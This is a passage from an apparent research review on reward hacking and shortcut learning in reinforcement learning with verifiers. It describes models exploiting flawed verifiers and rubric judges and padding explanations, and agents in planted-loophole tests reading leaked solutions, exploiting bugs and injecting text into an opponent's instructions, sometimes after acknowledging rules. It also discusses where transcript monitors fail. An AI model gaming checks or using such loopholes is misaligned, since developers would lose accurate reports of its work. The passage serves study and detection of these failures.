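| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was about half as common, and the model learned to solve the problems without it. A developer who knew only that both phrases were associated with slightly worse answers could not have predicted that only the first would ruin the model.

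A trigger also has to earn reward reliably for models to learn it. When "python" made a wrong answer pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not pick up the trick and learned almost as well as with an exact verifier. This is probably because correct answers always passed, so answering correctly became a more reliable way to earn reward as the models improved. The effect also depends on what a model tends to write. A Qwen model that had already been through instruction training never wrote "python", and the flaw had no effect on it.

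The verifier's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer gave worse results than accepting them on both sides, even though it halved the range of accepted errors. This was probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently. False rejections were much less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual.

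Egashira and colleagues also replaced the flawed verifier with the exact one for some training steps. Doing this at one step in ten repaired most of the damage from the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

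### Seven flawed verifiers for one task

Real verifiers rarely have a magic word, but they often check something easier than the task. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built seven verifiers with more realistic flaws and compared them with an exact one. The task was to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked an AI agent's action, such as sending an email. Each decision depended on up to ten features, including the user's role and whether the message contained personal data.

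The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all and find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does so if any one of them is removed. The true reward, called faithfulness, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the features cited in the explanation that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is how much of a minimal reason the explanation covers. Explanations lose points if they are too long or state the wrong decision.

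The researchers first measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it gives a higher score to the less faithful of two explanations, with ties counted as half. This measurement did not involve training a model on the verifier. They then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on each verifier for 150 steps. The model's faithfulness on new policies was 0.731 before training, and training on the exact verifier raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

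| Flawed verifier | Selection error | Final faithfulness (one or two runs) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | 0.714 | Learning stops |
| Checks whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.193 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Misreads each feature as cited or not cited 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted learning |
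| LLM judge extracts the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 | Little or no harm |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | Little or no harm |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |

The sufficiency verifier produced the clearest reward hacking. If a set of features is enough to determine the decision, it remains enough when more features are added, so an explanation that cites nearly every feature gets a full score. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on new policies while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in the run cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. The flawed verifier scored it 1.00, and the exact verifier scored it 0.55. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding.

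The verifier that checked only the decision failed because the model already stated the right decision almost every time. The rewards in a group were therefore usually equal, and 137 of the 150 steps taught the model nothing. Random misreadings pushed the reported score below the true one, so a developer would at least not have mistaken that run for a success.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these results:

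$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u$$

Damage is the faithfulness lost compared with training on the exact verifier, $s$ is the selection error, and $u$ is the share of steps that taught the model anything. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.21, close to the measured 0.20. But the researchers measured the selection errors in an audit after these training runs, so the close fit is not a successful prediction. An earlier audit, on a single policy, had ranked the verifiers it covered in nearly the same order.

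They then rewrote the training program and repeated the experiment in eight configurations, with two models and several technical settings. The four outcomes recurred in every configuration where they tested the full range of verifiers. The sufficiency verifier led to padding every time and did some damage in all ten new runs, though in three the damage was within the margin of error. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error.

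The size of the damage did not replicate. Damage from the sufficiency verifier averaged 0.218 in the original runs, but was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. The constants in the formula fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Differences in numerical precision and the number of trained parameters did not explain the gap, and its cause is still unknown.

The replication also gives stronger evidence than the original experiment that exploitable errors are worse than random ones. In the original runs, randomly misreading 15% of the features did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier. In the new runs with matching settings, the damage from misreading was only 0.018 and 0.012, compared with 0.083 and 0.093 for the sufficiency verifier.

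Even an accurate metric can fail to reveal padding if the test cases favour it. On five real policies not used in training, the padding model had the highest combined score of six models, 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the untrained model. It cited nearly every feature, so its recall was 0.965, which made up for its low precision. The differences in the combined score were within the margin of error, but a developer who looked only at that score would have seen no sign of a problem.

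### When the rubric asks for the wrong thing

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no exact verifier, so developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response to a given prompt. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This can fail if the judge misapplies the rubric or if the rubric leaves out something important.

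Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then marked the same responses against the same rubrics, and these marks were not used in training. The panel is less reliable than an exact verifier, but it agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

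The researchers looked for misapplied rubrics among the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Two larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) trained with the weak judge in medicine had nearly the same rise as the smaller one.

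The medical model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200, then fell by a quarter of what it had gained. This suggests that the rising share of wrong credits didn't just mean the model had run out of genuine improvements. The weak judge typically gave wrong credit to responses that met only one part of a two-part criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about seven times less often.

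Mahmoud and colleagues could also detect the decline without the panel. They gave the model the rubric and had it write responses, then measured the probability that the same model assigned to those responses without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score in every run, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which responses are wrong.

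Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the responses of the medical model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three judges compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

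The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A model can satisfy many of the first kind by adding more facts, warnings and formatting. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on a rebalanced rubric, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline. In the comparison without a rubric, judges were also instructed to mark down long lists containing errors, which may have strengthened the preference for the untrained model. Each configuration was trained only once.

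### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some verifiers that accept wrong work do not produce this pattern. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models using a real test suite with its ordinary flaws instead of planting new ones. The tests came from MBPP, a set of short programming problems that also appeared in the audits of checkers. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105.

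Zhang trained a small Qwen coding model on the same 250 problems with either the original tests or the extended ones as the reward. Each version had five runs of 400 steps. The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on new problems it scored only 0.20 points lower. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a gap below 1.5 points as acceptable, and the upper bound on the measured gap was 0.75.

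Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests and found that 47.57% were really wrong. The verifier therefore regularly rewarded incorrect programs, yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests did not grow during training. Two other small models showed no growth either, even after 800 training steps, though the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them.

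The wrong programs also looked like honest mistakes. The problem that produced the most wrong programs had 55, all different, and a search for deliberate tricks found none. The untrained models already made the same kinds of error, which suggests that the weak tests let existing mistakes through and that training did not introduce new ones. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count predicted well which problems would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80).

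The result is weaker evidence of safety than the 0.20-point gap suggests. Training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems, so even a perfect reward had little room to do better. The data do not rule out a gap of 0.75 points, which would be more than a quarter of that gain. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models might find tricks that these could not.

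*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes experiments that produced little hacking even though the researchers were trying to induce it. They built about 750 coding problems whose verifiers contained 26 kinds of exploitable flaw, and put hints about the flaws in the problem descriptions. They used a secure verifier to distinguish real solutions from hacks. The researchers tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were buggy programs that had passed tests that were not thorough.

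The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspected that this difference explained the slow learning in the earlier experiments, though it had not yet tested GPT-OSS in reinforcement learning.

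### Whether the model can find and repeat the trigger

These results make sense if the damage depends on whether a model can find a reusable way to make wrong answers pass. Gupta and Joshi draw the same conclusion from the studies they survey. Adding "python" works on every problem, citing extra features works on every policy, and adding relevant-sounding content works on most rubrics. But a bug that three particular tests happen to miss usually helps on only one problem.

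This also explains why a flaw that is harmless for one model can ruin another. In one experiment in the survey, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. On Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles with tests that a model can overwrite, two of eight models learned to hack without having seen examples of hacking. Models can also exploit deterministic checkers, and some that were trained to infer logical rules learned to list the expected answers instead.

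Arunkumar and colleagues argue that a model must be competent enough to learn a hack. The sufficiency verifier did almost no damage (0.017) to a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini, but did more (0.087) after the researchers gave the model more preliminary training. The uncertainty on each figure is between 0.03 and 0.04, so the difference could easily be chance. The idea is still plausible, and if it is right, a verifier that was safe for one model needs testing again with that model's successor.

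The explanation is easier to apply after training than before it. Conditional advantage and selection error are meant to predict the outcome in advance, but each has worked mainly on the kind of task its inventors designed it for. Both also require a trustworthy way to score at least a sample of outputs. Without one, a developer can look for possible triggers but cannot measure whether they occur with better or worse answers. The hack bias in Moya and colleagues' analysis has the same limitation, because it depends on the share of passing outputs that are wrong.

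The evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and none of the studies trained agents on long tasks with the kinds of verifier that developers use for such tasks.

In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but Qwen may have seen the benchmark's problems before. If so, its scores on such benchmarks can rise even when it learns nothing from the verifier. This problem does not affect Egashira and colleagues' results, because they generated new arithmetic problems and found the same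 pattern in OLMo3.

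## Detecting shortcuts by changing the task

Egashira and colleagues had a program that gave the correct answer to every problem, so they could see when their models stopped doing arithmetic. Developers rarely have such a program, but they often know how changing the task should affect the correct answer. For example, a working sort function that sorts [3, 1, 2] will also sort [30, 10, 20], but a lookup table of the visible tests will not. Researchers can therefore change something that should not matter and check whether the answer still works.

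Choosing the change takes knowledge from outside the data, which is what the proofs about spurious features require.

### Renaming the trains in a logic puzzle

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, applied this idea to puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and gives the direction in which each train travels. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions. The simplest example has two trains:

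| | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | train0 has a red car, train1 has a blue car | t1 has a red car, t2 has a blue car |
| Directions | train0 goes east, train1 goes west | t1 goes east, t2 goes west |
| Answer A: "a train goes east if it has a red car" | Passes | Passes |
| Answer B: "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" | Passes | Fails |

The ordinary verifier checks only whether an answer gives every listed train the right direction. Answer B passes by copying the directions from the question. Helff and colleagues then run the same answer on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name, while colours and other properties stay the same. Answer A depends only on colour, so it still works. Answer B refers to train0, which no longer exists, so it gives t1 no direction. An answer that passes on the original and fails on the copy is a shortcut. They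 call this method isomorphic perturbation testing, because two puzzles are isomorphic if they differ only in their names.

The model answers once and never sees the renamed puzzle. The test needs only that answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning and internal activity are hidden. It also detects lists of individual cases written to look like general rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, but it only listed individual cars and said that a train goes east if it has any of them.

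The benchmark had 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. On the hardest 250, the ordinary verifier would have ranked the models very differently from the renaming test:

| Model | Really solved | Shortcut | Total that the ordinary verifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 23.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 73.6% | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 5% |
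| GPT-5 (chat version) | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, would have come first even though it solved almost nothing.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR. They found none in the GPT-4 family, the Ministral models or the chat version of GPT-5, which, as far as outsiders know, were not trained with RLVR. Results varied among the models that were. GPT-5 took only four shortcuts on the benchmark. Two of the three Olmo 3 models took none, while Olmo 3.1 32B took 13. It had the same kind of training as one of the other two, but more of it, which fits the idea that RLVR gradually teaches the shortcut. But 13 cases in 1,000 is thin evidence, and the model families differ in many ways besides RLVR.

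Shortcuts were far more common on hard puzzles, with 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones across all models. About three-quarters came from GPT-5 Nano, so the totals mostly describe one model, but nearly all of GPT-5 Mini's shortcuts were on harder puzzles too. More reasoning effort led to both more solutions and more shortcuts from GPT-5 Mini. It took 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, while the share of the hardest puzzles it really solved rose from 8% to 23% to 44%. These results come from a single benchmark and from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

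Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each. One copy got its reward from the ordinary verifier and the other from the renaming check, with everything else the same. With the ordinary verifier, the ordinary score and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero throughout. Each setup was run only once, but the contrast is large and the design leaves few other explanations for it.

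A gap near zero rules out only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could still list the eastbound trains by describing each one in full, for example "it has a long red car and a short blue one, or it has three green cars". Renaming would not expose this shortcut because the trains' properties stay the same. Detecting it would require testing the answer on new trains.

### Editing a suspected feature out of a text

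The names in a logic puzzle certainly do not affect the correct answer. Researchers can rarely be so sure that a feature of ordinary language is irrelevant, so they have to guess which features a model might be relying on, remove each one and see whether the model's answer changes.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the guessing and the editing. Their main test used MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs with the labels "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". The method works as follows:

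1. A language model reads examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" or "not" in the second sentence.
2. The code runs on 5,000 examples. A pattern survives if it goes with one of the labels significantly more often than chance would explain, and does so again on examples held back for the purpose.
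3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a surviving pattern without changing the right label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still applies.
4. The researchers compare the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. A reliable drop means that the classifier was relying on the pattern.

The language model suggested 625 patterns for MNLI, and ten reached the editing stage. The edits confirmed nine of them for a classifier built on BERT and six for one built on RoBERTa, two older language models whose shortcuts earlier research had documented. Removing the overlap in words between the two sentences had the biggest effect, lowering the probability of "follows" by about 15 percentage points. Three patterns affected the BERT classifier but not the RoBERTa one, although both had trained on the same data,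 so finding a correlation in the data is not enough to tell whether a particular model uses it.

One pattern failed the test for both models even though it had the strongest statistical link to its label. Its average effect was 7.4 points, larger than the effects of two patterns that passed. It appears in only about 1% of the examples with its label, so the test may have had too few cases to confirm it.

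Ravuru and Srivastava measured false alarms on film reviews. Words such as "worst" go with negative reviews, but they are not a shortcut, because they express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. If an edit replaces such a word and the review stays negative, a sound classifier should not change its answer. The method confirmed none of the five patterns it tested as shortcuts on one set of reviews, and none of the eight on another. This is a good result, but it comes from a single training run of BERT on each set.

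The test is valid only if the edits preserve the right answer. A human audit of 100 accepted edits found that 94 did. The other six could not produce a 15-point drop by themselves, but the problem is worse when the suspected feature is closely related to the task. When a classifier had to label online comments as toxic or not, the method confirmed all ten patterns. Several were mentions of a religion or ethnic group, which are clearly spurious. The largest drop, about 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so this drop is evidence of a shortcut only if the edited comments were still as toxic as before. The edits also often removed several patterns at once, so the drop overstates the effect of each one alone.

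### Finding a shortcut in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, tested whether a similar method finds shortcuts they had planted. They trained five classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter, and five others on recordings without the second sound. To check which of the planted shortcuts the first five had learned, they tested each one on recordings of the target with the second sound and on different recordings of the target without it.

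| Target and planted sound | Accuracy with the planted sound | Accuracy without it | What the method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | No mention of a clock |

The accuracies give equal weight to recordings with and without the target. The first four classifiers had learned the shortcut, while the dog classifier had not.

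The detection method, which did not use these comparisons, masked tenth-of-a-second pieces of each recording and recorded how the classifier's output changed. It then kept only the pieces that mattered most and had six audio-language models describe them. A language model picked out descriptions that recurred across recordings and discarded any that fewer than three of the six models supported.

The method named three of the four learned shortcuts and missed the wind. It did not name the planted sound for the dog classifier or for any of the five classifiers trained without one, so it had no false alarms about planted sounds in these six cases. But for the clean applause classifier, it reported "explosion", probably because the audio models misclassified the clapping, and "beep", probably from music that the masking had cut off. Someone who did not know what to look for would have had to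 listen to the recordings to rule these out.

### Searching for biases in reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested reward models for five attributes that its researchers had chosen beforehand. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose the attributes instead. It looked at responses and their scores, suggested what the reward model might favour, and then refined the suggestions that did best in tests. Each test used pairs of responses that other language models had rewritten to differ in one attribute, $A$. The attribute counts as a bias if

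$$\text{average}\bigl[r(y_A) - r(y_{\text{not } A})\bigr] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_A$ and $y_{\text{not } A}$ are the versions with and without the attribute, and $J(A)$ is how often an LLM judge prefers the version with it. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplies the knowledge of what should not earn a higher score.

The search produced 17 candidates for Skywork-V2-8B, which was then the top open model on a leading benchmark for reward models. Ten of them passed when tested on new prompts. In answers about politics, the reward model preferred text with three spaces between words. When users asked about events that had never happened, it preferred answers with invented details, while the judge preferred those answers only 15.6% of the time.

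Some of the ten biases are more debatable. When users asked for support for a conspiracy theory, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that suggested seeing a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. This counts as a bias because the judge rated it unfavourably, and a different judge might not have. Some preferences appear only on certain prompts. Lists raised the score by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, so an audit that used only the mixture would have missed the preference.

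Wang and colleagues added artificial biases to a reward model to check what their search might overlook. The language model usually suggested the right attribute if a fair share of the sampled responses had it and a fair share did not. It did much worse with attributes that were rare or nearly universal. This gap is serious if the reward model will be used to train another model, because training can make rare behaviour common.

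Editing in only one direction can also give a false result, because a rewrite may change the score for unrelated reasons. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore edits in both directions. It adds the suspected behaviour to the lower-scoring of two responses, which should raise that response's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower that one's. The paper tested GPT-4o's explanations of three reward models' preferences. Adding the behaviour had the expected effect for 46% to 50% of the explanations, but only 35% to 38% passed both tests. Explainers trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%. Clumsy rewriting may account for some of the failures, but a plausible explanation of why a response scored well is evidently weak evidence until someone has tested it.

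### Removing information that should matter

A test can also work the other way round, by removing something that the solution needs. If a model still gets the answer right, it must have found it by another route. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the sentence pairs in MNLI, so that "the dog chased a cat" would become "the chased a". They measured how much of each model's performance survived:

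$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

where $s_{\text{original}}$ and $s_{\text{changed}}$ are the accuracies before and after the deletion, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. An $R$ of 100 means that the deletion did no harm, and an $R$ of 0 means that the model can now only guess.

With the nouns deleted, models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a similar data set whose writers deliberately tried to fool models. This suggests that MNLI contains cues that remain without the nouns, such as a "not" in the second sentence. But MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have remembered its answers. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built 368 new sentence pairs from recent Wikipedia text. All eight language models they tested kept more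 of their performance on pairs written in MNLI's style than on pairs written to avoid its known cues. When the researchers instead deleted the function words that carry those cues, the advantage reversed. Memory cannot explain these results, because none of the models could have seen the new pairs.

However, a model can answer a damaged question correctly without using a shortcut. Models also did well on damaged questions from BioASQ, a biomedical data set, because they already knew many of the answers. The test can also understate how much performance survives. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs. Based on raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance, but correcting for its preference for one answer raised the figure to 49%.

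Repeating such a test during training can show when a model begins to ignore its input. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) used RLVR to train a model to answer questions about videos, and regularly tested whether altering the videos changed the answers. Its shortcut score, which is higher when the answers don't change, stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 for about 16 steps, then rose to about 0.91 within roughly a dozen more. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve.

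A verifier needs both kinds of test, because a model that ignores an input entirely will pass any test that changes only irrelevant parts of it. *PerturBot* (2026) studies robots that follow written instructions. A robot should not reach for a distracting object, but it should reach for the same object when told to. Removing the robot's wrist camera made it avoid the distraction more often, which looks like an improvement, but it found the requested object in only 48% of trials. With the study's own training method, the robot reached for the distraction in 20% of trials, compared with 68% after ordinary training, and still picked the requested object in 90%.

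### Planting a loophole and logging its use

Researchers can detect some shortcuts by changing the agent's surroundings rather than the input. They plant a shortcut where the agent might find it and automatically record whether the agent uses it, so nobody has to judge from a transcript whether the agent cheated. This helps when an agent copies a correct solution from a file, because a correct solution passes every variation of the input.

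In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. The agent could play the game or look around a small file system. In single-player games, the files included either the hidden solution or source code with a deliberate bug. The Tower of Hanoi program, for instance, let players put a larger disc on a smaller one. In two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's instructions, and another let the agent insert text into what the opponent would read. The table gives the share of three-game sessions in which an agent used the loophole.

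| Model | Read the solution | Exploited the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Inserted text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
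| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% | 2.9% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% | 0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% | 2.9% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

The average over all models was 17.2%, but the models differed in which shortcuts they took. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bugs least often and inserted text far more often than any other model. GLM-5.1 rarely read the solution but read its opponent's instructions in most sessions. The bug figures are based on about 25 sessions per model, so one session changes a model's rate by about four percentage points.

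The log records an agent's actions but not the reasons for them. An agent may open a file while exploring, and a weak player may put a large disc on a small one by mistake. The instructions did not forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think that much of the behaviour was deliberate. Some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and in a series of ten Wordle games, a model that had read the solution once almost always did so again. As with the train puzzles, most models took the shortcut more often when the game was harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less frequent but did not eliminate them.

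Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic programming and system administration tasks from an existing benchmark. They added a folder named "admin" that contained the official solution and the tests, as if someone had left it there by accident. A program logged any access to these files. Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions, from no warning to an explicit ban.

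| Agent | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

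The heading of the second column of figures paraphrases the instruction. Roth and colleagues consider that column the most realistic, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but cannot describe a loophole that nobody has found yet. The general instruction roughly halved the rate for four of the agents, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used the folder more often with it than without it. In one task, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the official solution was the vulnerability in question, followed by the conclusion that copying it was legitimate problem-solving.

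When agents were given no warning, the figures are harder to interpret as cheating, because the folder's description states what the files are for but does not tell agents to keep out. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, found the full solution in them, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the work without the file. In the log, this counts the same as a concealed copy. GLM-5.2, by contrast, had been told not to read the folder's contents, but reasoned that running the files there might still be allowed.

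Because a planted loophole catches only agents that use it, an agent that passes the tests in some other improper way counts as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking. They also ran four of the agents, all except Gemini, on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and an agent can pass only by cheating, the four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks with opportunities to cheat, they cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 used the planted folder most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A developer who had run only one of the three benchmarks could have concluded that these agents almost always cheat or almost never do, depending on the benchmark.

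## Detecting shortcuts by reading transcripts, reasoning and internal activity

Unlike a test with a planted loophole, a monitor that examines an agent's work can catch shortcuts that nobody planted and needs no special version of the task. Some monitors see only the agent's actions and outputs, while others also read the model's written reasoning or measure activity inside the model.

A monitor's recall is the share of rollouts with shortcuts that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest rollouts it flags. If shortcuts are rare, a monitor can do well on both measures and still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 rollouts, or 2%, contain a shortcut. A monitor with 90% recall flags 180 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 490 of the 9,800 honest rollouts, so only 180 of its 670 flags, about 27%, are right. Perfect recall would raise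 this to just 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 65%.

Many studies report a single number, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is precision, here the share of flags that are right, and $R$ is recall. The monitor in the example has an F1 of 0.41. On a test set in which half the rollouts contain shortcuts, the same monitor would have an F1 of 0.92. Researchers usually build their test sets to contain many shortcuts, so a published F1 can be much higher than a monitor would get in ordinary use.

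### Judging what the agent did

The simplest monitor is an LLM judge that reads a transcript of the agent's work. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested such judges on 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 invented the transcripts, which cover 54 kinds of shortcut and average 26 messages. Its instructions were to make the shortcuts subtle and to write honest transcripts that would take effort to recognise as honest. Three software engineers labelled the results and rejected about a fifth.

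The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a macro-F1 of 0.45 when it read one transcript at a time. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for finding shortcuts and for finding honest transcripts. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if half the transcripts contained shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest transcript, but it missed most of the shortcuts, including examples of types it had been able to write itself.

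The judges did better when they could compare ten transcripts at once. GPT-5.2 scored 0.63, and Claude Opus 4.5's score rose by 0.34. A developer using GRPO could make such comparisons without generating extra transcripts, because training already produces a group of attempts at each task. But the judges were worse at naming the kind of shortcut when honest transcripts made up 25% of the group than when they made up 90%. Comparison may therefore help least once a shortcut has become common during training.

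Even with comparison, the judges mostly missed shortcuts that they could recognise only from the meaning or context of the work. When naming the kind of exploit, they scored between 0.6 and 0.95 on mechanical ones, such as changing a test, but between 0 and 0.4 on ones such as using leaked information or abusing a tool. Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts per judge to find out why. Judges often passed a shortcut because the user in the transcript had accepted the result or the agent had openly described what it was doing. They also tended to treat a degenerate solution as merely poor engineering.

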